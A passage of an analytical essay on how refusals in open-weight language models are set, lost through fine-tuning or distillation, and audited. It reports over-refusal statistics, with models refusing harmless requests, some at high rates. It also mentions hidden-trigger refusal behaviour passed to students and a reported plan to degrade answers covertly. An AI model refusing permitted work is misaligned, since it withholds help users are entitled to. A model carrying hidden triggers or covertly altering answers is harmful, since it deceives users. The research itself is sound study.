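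A cautious default can hurt an open-weight model's reputation in its first week, when most people try it unmodified, even if the default is easy to change. Llama 2 therefore complicates the economic argument that such a default would drive few users away because they can change it. Anyone who ran the model could delete the system prompt, but users still complained and Meta gave in. Some users probably didn't know which text their software was adding, while others deleted the prompt and found that the model still refused too much.

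Soon after Meta dropped its safety prompt, Mistral began offering an optional one. Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter chat model had fully complied with 64% of the unsafe questions in XSTest. After Röttger and colleagues shared examples with the company, it published the prompt and a note saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated. With the prompt, full compliance fell to 3.5%, while full or partial refusals of safe questions rose from 1.6% to 18.8%. The prompt, which begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth", resembles Meta's. Mistral may have based it on Meta's, although prompts asking for a polite and harmless assistant tend to be similar anyway. Mistral's prompt affected safety much more than Meta's had because Mistral had trained so little refusal into the model itself.

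Hugging Face's library could also spread Meta's default system prompt. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* shows a setting that turned off this prompt in the built-in Llama template. The library applied that template to any Llama-type model that lacked its own template, so a derivative could receive Meta's instructions even if its maker had never chosen them. The removal of built-in templates in 2024 ended this.

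In May 2026, the hosting company Replicate still listed the old prompt as the default on its *meta/llama-2-7b-chat* page for one fixed version of the model. Customers were not locked in, since they could replace the prompt by filling in one field, but those who left the field empty still got a default that Meta had abandoned in 2023.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta's later prompts became shorter, and then openly permissive. Meta's Llama 3.1 documentation shows a system message with two dates and "You are a helpful assistant". For Llama 3.2, pcuenq proposed in *Update chat template* that system prompts be allowed when the model handles images. Meta's team accepted the change but recommended not using a system prompt unless the app needed tools.

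Llama 4 came with a long suggested prompt in April 2025. According to the Llama 4 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language.

| Subject | Llama 2's default prompt | Llama 4's suggested prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Be respectful | No need to be respectful when the user asks for something rude |
| Social values | Be socially unbiased and positive | Never lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive |
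| Ethics | Avoid unethical content | Avoid phrases that imply moral superiority, such as "it's unethical to" |
| Politics | Not mentioned | Do not refuse political prompts |
| Danger | Avoid dangerous or illegal content | Not mentioned |

Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* singled out the line about not lecturing people. The two prompts are nearly opposite in tone, but they don't show that Llama 4 is less safe than Llama 2. Meta may have moved rules about dangerous content from the prompt into training. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that either prompt would mainly change how readily the model refuses.

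Meta's original software for Llama 2 added the cautious prompt by default, but Meta presented the Llama 4 prompt as a basic template for developers to customise. If a developer doesn't add the Llama 4 prompt, the app gets only the behaviour that Meta trained into the weights.

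## Experiments on how safety behaviour is kept, lost or copied

The refusals a developer trains into a model reach users unchanged only if nobody trains the model further. Airbnb and Anysphere both did further training, as does anyone who makes a derivative by fine-tuning. Experiments can show how much of the original safety behaviour remains after this training, and whether training a model on another model's outputs also copies the other model's refusals.

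### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Training a model only on school maths problems can make it answer harmful requests more often. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, showed that the size of this effect depends on the text around the training examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on grade-school maths problems, with and without Meta's cautious system prompt, then tested each version on 400 harmful requests, both with and without that prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table counts only answers rated 5 as harmful compliance.

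| Llama 2 7B | Safety prompt in use | Harmful compliance | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| Original model | Yes | 0% | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned without the prompt | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the prompt | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the prompt | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuned without the prompt | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using Meta's prompt both during and after training gave the worst result. It would also have been the natural choice in the summer of 2023, when the prompt was Meta's default and developers normally trained a model in the format they meant to use it in. Leaving the prompt out of training and restoring it afterwards kept most of the refusals but lowered the maths score by about three and a half points.

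The proposed reason is that a model ties what it learns to the format it learned it in. If a model practises answering every question under a safety prompt, it may come to treat that prompt as a cue to answer. This would explain why the version trained with the prompt was safer when the prompt was removed. A prompt that was absent from training keeps more of its old effect. Training with Meta's safety prompt and then switching to a different one didn't solve the problem, so the effect isn't tied to one exact wording. Lyu and colleagues say they don't understand the mechanism well.

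Leaving the prompt out of training and restoring it afterwards also worked well with other models and data, though the size of the losses and the worst combination varied a lot. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on maths raised harmful compliance from 0.75% to 27% with the prompt in both training and use, but only to 4.5% with it only in use. The rate was highest, at 36.25%, with the prompt only in training, although the original model had already complied with 27.25% of the requests without the prompt. Training Llama 2 on medical conversations, the case closest to the health app, raised the rate much less, from 1.05% to 3.75% with the prompt in both stages and to 1.5% with it only in use. In a single run on a general instruction dataset, the rate was 36.25% with the prompt in neither stage, 21.5% with it in both and 2.5% with it only in use.

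A fine-tuner can also restore refusals. Mixing 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe answers into the maths training brought harmful compliance close to zero on similar requests. But on 100 harmful requests in a very different style, the version with the safety prompt in both stages still complied with 12, down from 38 without the added examples. The repaired model refuses the kinds of request the fine-tuner included, which may be a narrower range than Meta had taught it to refuse.

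### Distilling in the chat template

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied how the prompt template used in distillation affects a model's safety. The student model learns from a reference answer and from the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to each possible next token. They used 11,435 harmless examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and three small students, each with a larger teacher from its own family. They trained one version of each student in its family's chat template and another on plain text without the template's markers. They then ran the main tests on all the models in the chat template.

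HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, so higher scores in those columns mean more harmful compliance. The usefulness score measures how much the model's wording overlaps with reference answers, which is fairly crude.

| Student | Training format | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (original) | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| | Plain text | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
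| | Chat template | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None (original) | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| | Plain text | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| | Chat template | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None (original) | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| | Plain text | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| | Chat template | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

Training in the chat template made every student more useful and less safe than training on plain text. The Llama student's usefulness and harmful compliance both jumped early in template training but rose gradually in plain-text training. When half of the Gemma student's examples used the template, it gained about 90% of the template's extra usefulness but only about 60% of its extra harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench.

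The change appeared in the models' internal activations as well as their wording. Budathoki and colleagues measured the "refusal direction", the direction in a model's activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A similarity of 1 to the original model would mean this direction had not moved. Students trained on plain text scored 0.97 to 0.99, and those trained in the chat template scored 0.53 to 0.75.

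The plain-text students may have kept their refusals because they learned less. Their usefulness rose by 1.3 to 4.9 points, compared with 6.5 to 9.2 for the others, and learning less would also move a student's refusal direction less. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because the plain-text Llama student did worse on HarmBench than a more useful model they had fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher. That argument depends on the 29.8% in the table, which looks like an outlier because a variant of their distillation method gave 12.6% in the same condition.

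They also conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their results seem to show a large loss of safety only when both use the chat template. Gemma's score on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% when teacher and student both used the template, 18.3% when only the student did, 16.9% when only the teacher did and 19.2% when neither did. They give no usefulness scores for the mismatched pairs, so perhaps those students simply learned little from a teacher working in another format.

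### Whether a shared format makes safety easier to overwrite

Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on plain text, so we can check one study against the other. When tested in the chat format, their plain-text version scored 31.9% on maths, against 33.4% for the chat-trained version, and was somewhat safer. This suggests that the training format affects safety even when both versions learn about the same amount, although the difference is far smaller than Gemma's.

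Both teams also tested their models on plain text. The table shows both sets of harmful compliance rates. The teams used different requests and judges, so only comparisons within one model are meaningful.

| Model and later training | Tested in the chat format | Tested on plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 2.75% | 11.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, plain text | 7.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat format | 11.0% | 34.1% |
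| Gemma 2 2B, original | 16.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain text | 19.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat format | 51.4% | 71.5% |

The studies agree well on this. Plain-text training did most of its damage on plain text, which the standard tests don't cover, while training in the chat format weakened refusals in both formats. Both teams recommend training in a format that differs from the one in use. Lyu and colleagues would leave out the safety prompt during training, and Budathoki and colleagues would leave out the chat markers. Either approach works best for a company that controls how people reach its model, which a developer who publishes the weights does not.

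The fact that many developers share one chat format probably doesn't matter in itself. The three students used three different chat templates, and all three lost safety. Qwen2.5 uses ChatML, the most widely copied format, but its rise on HarmBench fell between those of Llama and Gemma, and its rise on SORRY-Bench was close to Llama's and far below Gemma's. The loss seems to depend on whether later training uses the format in which the model first learned to refuse. A template stored with the model makes that match easy, because it gives anyone who fine-tunes the model the right format. The converter that keeps developers from being locked in to a chat format may therefore also help them overwrite the model's original safety behaviour.

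That last step is an inference. Testing it would require teaching two copies of one model the same refusals in different chat formats, then fine-tuning each copy in both formats. Newer models would also be worth testing, since none of the open-weight models in these two studies came out after 2024.

### What a student picks up from its teacher

Distillation can add safety behaviour as well as remove it. DeepSeek made small reasoning models by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from R1, and documented no safety training for the small models themselves. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that the way the Llama-based model opened its reasoning often determined whether it refused, and that the same openings led to broadly similar outcomes in the Qwen-based model. They suggest that both models may have inherited this pattern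 from R1. This is plausible, but the sample was small, and the same openings might have a similar effect on models distilled from a different teacher.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran a better-controlled test. They used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to risk harm to people for a business goal and one less willing. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and the training data contained no refusals or harmful requests. They trained student models from three model families on these answers, then tested them on workplace dilemmas that pitted a business goal against someone's safety.

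| Student | Chose the safer option after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher | After learning from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | 51.5% | 28.1% |

A teacher model's attitude to risk can pass into another company's model through ordinary science answers. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and Granite then showed almost no difference. Much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Ignoring those tokens during training shrank the gap by 28% for Qwen2.5 and 64% for Granite, compared with ignoring the same number of random ones. The gap remained after another model paraphrased the answers. It also remained after later training on people's safety preferences, which made all the students more cautious but left those with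 the harm-accepting teacher less cautious than the rest.

Tang and Yen found no consistent transfer on standard tests of refusal. This result doesn't rule out transfer, because the two teachers complied with 5.5% and 5% of the HarmBench requests, which left hardly any difference for the students to inherit.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teacher models with a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' written answers picked up little of this behaviour, but those trained on the teachers' token probabilities could pick up substantially more. Companies that copy a closed model through its public service usually have to work from its text, so they can probably copy a broad tendency more easily than a narrow rule about one kind of request.

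Over-refusal is harder to predict. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless prompts on an ethics test, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models also leaked less private information on one of the paper's privacy tests (5.1% against 22.4%). In *SafeSteer* (2026), which presents a method for passing on safety behaviour, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions but its students did not copy this behaviour, so the distillation method evidently matters as much as the teacher.

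Deliberately copying another model's refusals can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result after training Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. Using another model's safety data can also weaken reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% safety gain for a DeepSeek-distilled model trained on safety data from Qwen3-8B, but reasoning got worse in every test where the data came from a different model family. A developer competing on reasoning scores therefore has a good reason to write its own safety data.

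### Copied phrases and public datasets

The wording of refusals is easy to copy. In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 50 responses from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 50 of Llama's own refusals, reworded to begin with "I apologize". They tested all the models on 510 prompts that they thought a model should refuse.

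| Model | Most common opening | Plain refusals | Refusals with advice or analysis | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | "I apologize" (58%) | 279 | 203 | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | "I cannot" (60%) | 341 | 95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, after 50 Claude responses | "I apologize" (89%) | 127 | 346 | 92.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, after 50 of its own, reworded | "I apologize" (83%) | 305 | 159 | 91.0% |

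After training on Claude's responses, Llama apologised far more often than Claude did, but the copy trained on Llama's own responses apologised almost as often. A phrase is therefore poor evidence of where a model's refusals came from. The switch from plain refusals to refusals with advice is more interesting, because it was much larger with Claude's responses than with Llama's own. However, the 50 training prompts apparently came from the same 510 prompts. The experiment also had no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether Llama had learned Claude's judgement about borderline requests or had just learned to refuse more.

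Developers can also pick up other models' refusals from public training data, without choosing a teacher. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected and labelled 8,650 examples of refusals from public post-training datasets. Of these, 4,894 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains real conversations with chatbots, while 1,315 came from OpenOrca and 884 from a ShareGPT collection, both made up largely of answers by OpenAI's models. Only 27 came from Dolly, so the students in the template experiment probably saw very few refusals while they were losing their own.

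Some of the refusals concern things a model should not do, such as reveal private information, while others concern things it cannot do, such as produce an image or report recent news. A model trained on the second kind could learn to refuse tasks it can do. None of the refusals that von Recum and colleagues found concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so a developer who relied on these datasets would have to cover the most dangerous requests some other way. They searched for examples that resembled known refusals, so their counts don't give the share of refusals in each dataset. They also note that some dataset makers remove refusals on purpose, to produce models that refuse less than closed models do.

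### The dispute over distilling American models

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale and purpose of these campaigns and the use of proxies to get around restrictions.

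If these claims are correct, text from American models helped to train R1 and the Qwen family, which are among the most widely used open-weight models. The advisory's summary is about capabilities, such as reasoning and domain-specific functions, so it doesn't show that American refusals are also spreading through Chinese models. A company that wants those capabilities has good reason to discard refusals, because a model can't learn maths from a refusal to solve a problem.

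To show that refusals spread this way, we would first need to know what the training data contained. Training records would show this, but the companies are unlikely to publish them. If the developers filtered out refusals, a general attitude to risk could still have carried over, as it did in Tang and Yen's experiment. But that isn't the same as a convention about which requests to refuse.

A model's behaviour could provide indirect evidence of copying. American models respond differently to some borderline requests, such as certain questions about overdoses. If a Chinese model had copied Claude, its responses to these requests should match Claude's more often than they match GPT's or Gemini's, and more often than its predecessor's did before the alleged copying began. Similar apologies would not be enough evidence, nor would similar refusals of requests that nearly every developer rejects.

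Other explanations would also have to be ruled out. A model can pick up OpenAI's refusals from the OpenOrca dataset without its developer sending any requests to OpenAI. Developers can also train refusals directly. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek gave R1 a stage of safety training with a reward model built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same tasks, one with answers from an American model and one with answers from elsewhere, then give both the same safety training and compare what they refuse. A positive result would show that refusals can spread through training on another model's answers.

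It may become harder to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on another model's responses. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want American companies to alter their responses subtly, without telling the user, when they are confident that a request is part of a malicious distillation campaign. A student model trained on those responses could behave differently from the model that ordinary customers use, even if the student's developer had copied every response it received.

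## Audits of refusals and studies of how users react

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave 21 open-weight models identical prompts and found no common default. On one test, the share of harmless requests a model refused ranged from 0.04% to 40.7%. This suggests that a few developers don't set refusals for everyone else, since popular open-weight models should then refuse roughly the same requests.

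### Two kinds of mistake

The audit sorts each response into one of three groups: a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. It then calculates

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)  and  harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt).

Llama 3.3 70B did the sorting for the main results, and Qwen2.5 32B repeated it as a check. Each model received the prompts in its own chat template if it had one, so the results should reflect any default system prompt the template adds.

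The table shows results on OR-Bench, which contains 80,359 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.88% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Llama-3-8B refused about fourteen times as many harmless requests as Qwen-2.5-7B and was no better at refusing harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how often a model refuses harmless requests is almost unrelated to how often it complies with harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.032 across 21 models. But that correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still answered many of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published figures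 is about −0.40, so models that refuse more harmless requests may well comply with fewer harmful ones, though twenty models are too few to be sure (p is about 0.08). Audits still need to measure both rates, because models that refuse similar numbers of harmless requests can differ greatly in how many harmful ones they answer.

The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). On another test, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. One of the researchers read 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and reportedly sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts add up to more than 50, so they can't both be right if the judges gave different labels each time. Small differences in harmful compliance therefore mean little, though a gap as large as the one between Qwen-2.5-7B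 and DeepSeek-R1-7B is harder to attribute to the choice of judge.

OR-Bench's harmless requests are meant to be difficult, so Llama-3-8B's refusal rate of one in nine there doesn't apply to ordinary questions. On BOLD, a set of 7,201 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, it refused 2.8%. Wrong refusals also affect some groups more than others. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

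### Whether a family keeps its refusals

Al Hasan and Biswas also claim that refusals are stable within model families, across generations and sizes. If so, we could infer a lot about which refusals reach users from how popular each family is. The published rates support the claim much better for Qwen than for Llama. ToxiGen, in the last column, is a set of about 251,000 statements about demographic groups, half of them toxic.

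| Model | OR-Bench over-refusal | OR-Bench harmful compliance | ToxiGen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 8.61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 1.99% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 3.24% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 2.67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% |

The audit describes Llama's over-refusal rate on ToxiGen as rising from 6.62% for Llama 2 to 8.61% for Llama 3.1, but omits the 17.08% in between. On OR-Bench, the rate fell by two-thirds from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which Meta released three months later. Llama-3.3-70B refused even fewer harmless requests, but it is a much larger model and judged its own answers.

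The statistical test doesn't help much. Its p-values, 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance, are both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The over-refusal result comes from six numbers, the ToxiGen rates of three Llama and three Qwen models. The test compares the gap between Llama's average (10.8%) and Qwen's (3.1%) with the variation inside each family. Even a much lower p-value would only have shown that Llama refuses more than Qwen. Al Hasan and Biswas cite Qwen's variance of 0.12 as evidence of stability, but Llama's variance, calculated from the same table, is about 31.

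A family name can also hide a change of post-training. The audit doesn't name the base of DeepSeek-R1-7B, but the only R1 model DeepSeek published at that size is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek built the 32-billion-parameter version on the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. That version allows a cleaner comparison with Alibaba's own assistant, because both come from the same pretrained weights.

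| Post-training on Qwen2.5-32B | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek's, using R1's outputs | 0.13% | 15.69% |

Both versions rarely refused harmless requests, but only Alibaba's reliably avoided unsafe answers. This supports the audit's claim that post-training matters more than architecture. DeepSeek built its version from weights that didn't yet have Alibaba's refusals, so it didn't remove them. This is one way that counts of Qwen derivatives can overstate how far those refusals spread.

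### Newer models and the laxest answer

The Llama and Qwen models in the audit all date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how Qwen3, gpt-oss or Gemma 4 behave. More recent tests tend to cover a single subject. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents one for biology, with 542 prompts written by fifteen experts with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users, including 249 about the most dangerous topics, such as how to evade DNA order screening. It should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology and widely known facts about risky subjects.

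Marshall and colleagues report that some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless science questions. They also warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which someone takes each question to whichever model will answer it. This complicates the economic prediction that refusals have almost no network effect, because one model's refusal to help with a pathogen protects the public more if other models refuse too. That benefit is a reason to have common rules, but it gives companies no commercial reason to follow them because they don't earn anything from it.

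*BioTIER* includes a public tracker of both kinds of mistake over time. Researchers could use a record like this to test whether independently trained models are moving towards the market leader's refusals, which a single audit can't show.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

Refusals about Chinese politics are the clearest case of a government shaping the defaults of open-weight models, because Chinese rules restrict political content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The table shows how often models refused when asked in Chinese.

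| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models, including an altered Llama 2 | 0% to 2.8% |

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't just more cautious about everything. Counting only refusals also understates the difference, because about 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data and intended users.

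Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared how each model responded to the same political request when only the setting changed, from China to a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly removed calls to gather more readily than criticism. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused some plain criticism.

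The difference between settings appeared among open-weight models too. But Liu and colleagues couldn't separate refusals that come from the weights from those added by a server, and only refusals in the weights remain when someone downloads the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether newer models assist with influence campaigns, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 55 percentage points. The critical claims appear in mainstream Western reporting, so refusing them doesn't protect anyone from falsehoods. Like Liu and colleagues' results, these figures include censorship by providers, so they may not describe a copy on someone's own machine.

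*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides better evidence that some of this behaviour is in the weights. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 until its internal activity on harmless text matched that of the post-trained version. The two models then matched on every kind of prompt except those about sensitive Chinese politics, where their activity still differed widely. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. Alibaba's post-training therefore seems to have specifically changed how the model handles these topics.

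Chinese models don't all refuse at high rates. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1, also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. The model clearly refused only 13. It may have evaded others, which wouldn't appear in that count, but R1 showed a much stronger pattern of censorship. Two leading Chinese developers working under the same national rules evidently released models with quite different defaults.

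Models derived from R1 can keep its political refusals or lose them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), summarising research on R1, reports that its censorship carried over to models distilled from it. This is more direct evidence of refusals spreading between models than anything in the dispute over American models, because the teacher is known. The distilled models are built on Llama and Qwen, so an American model such as Llama can acquire Chinese political refusals. Yet *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes variants of R1 that answer political questions after further training on factual answers, and still reason well. Other researchers got a similar result by editing the weights. A company that uses R1 therefore gets the refusals unless it knows about them and cares enough to remove them.

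Both American and Chinese models are cautious about political content. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that R1 and Llama 3.1 both refused political content that showed almost no malicious intent. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Models from all five developers were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

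### What a refusal costs on a leaderboard

Users' reactions give developers a reason to change what their models refuse. On the public website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Developers advertise the resulting rankings. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier that labelled the rest with 88% accuracy.

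| Response | Share of responses | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |

To see what this could do to a ranking, suppose a model wins 36% of its comparisons when it answers and 8% when it refuses on ethical grounds. If it refuses a share q of all prompts, then

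overall win rate = 36% − q × 28 percentage points.

Refusing 2% of prompts lowers the win rate by 0.56 percentage points, and refusing 10% lowers it by 2.8. The Elo scale converts a rating lead D into an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>). Between evenly matched models, a lead of one Elo point adds about 0.144 percentage points to that score.

| Prompts refused | Loss in win rate | Elo points lost | Elo points lost if a tie counts as half a win |
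|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.56 points | About 4 | About 3 |
| 10% | 2.8 points | About 20 | About 16 |

The third column equates the fall in win rate with a fall in expected score, which overstates the penalty because refusals often end in a tie. The calculation also assumes that the model would have done as well as usual on the prompts it refused and, more importantly, that its rivals' behaviour stays the same. Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time, half its overall rate. Refusing lowers a model's score less when its rival also refuses, so each developer has more reason to answer a borderline prompt if the others already do.

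A loss of 4 points is tiny, because a model with a 4-point lead should score about 50.6% against its rival. No user would notice that difference, though it could decide which of two close models ranks higher. A 20-point loss matters more, but few models would refuse 10% of what people ask on the Arena.

Most of the loss comes from refusing prompts that are probably harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. On these figures, a typical model could gain nearly 4 Elo points by answering all the unflagged prompts, and between 1 and 2 more by answering the flagged ones too. The tool misses some dangerous requests, but a developer who wants to climb the ranking has much more to gain from reducing over-refusal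 than from complying with harmful requests.

Wording also matters. Longer ethical refusals did better than short ones, and answers with an ethical caveat did about as well overall as ordinary answers, although they won only 27% of direct comparisons with them. Experiments outside the Arena also found that wording affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 query-response pairs. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and people's motives for asking made almost no difference. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. The same participants were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, so satisfaction is a poor guide to what a health app should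 do. But an app that gave the dose on the leaflet, with a caution and a crisis line, could avoid most of the negative reaction to a refusal.

Arena voters choose to take part and are mostly trying models out. A hospital deciding what to buy may want the refusals that these voters dislike. Of the quantities in the earlier inequality for when a stricter default benefits a developer, Pasch's study helps to estimate the users lost, but not the cautious customers gained or the incidents avoided.

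### What a refusal costs in a conversation

We can't tell from a lost vote whether the user leaves. A company could test this by refusing some users at random, but it would have to answer risky requests that it normally refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead used the fact that models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appeared ten times in the logs of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once.

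Let T be 1 if the model's first response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the user then sends another message. Kireyev estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

where Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal and Y(0) what the same user would do after an answer. In words, τ is how much a refusal changed the chance of continuing, in the conversations where the model did refuse.

Nobody observes both outcomes for one conversation, and exact duplicates are too rare to rely on alone. Kireyev therefore used each prompt's meaning and a risk score to train one statistical model to predict how likely the prompt was to be refused, and others to predict how likely the user was to continue. For a refused conversation, the method compares what the user did with the predicted chance of continuing after an answer. It then corrects those predictions using answered conversations, giving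 more weight to those whose prompts looked likely to be refused.

The adjustment matters because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue the conversation, whether or not the model refuses. For Koala 13B, an early open-weight model, the raw gap in continuation rates between refused and answered conversations was 21 percentage points, and the adjusted gap was 3.

Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. A refusal clearly reduced the chance of continuing in seven of them, by 3 to 17 points, and had no clear effect in the other six. These are some of the results:

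| Model and users | Effect on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| Vicuna 33B (open-weight) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| Vicuna 13B (open-weight) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, general users | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, users sending risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
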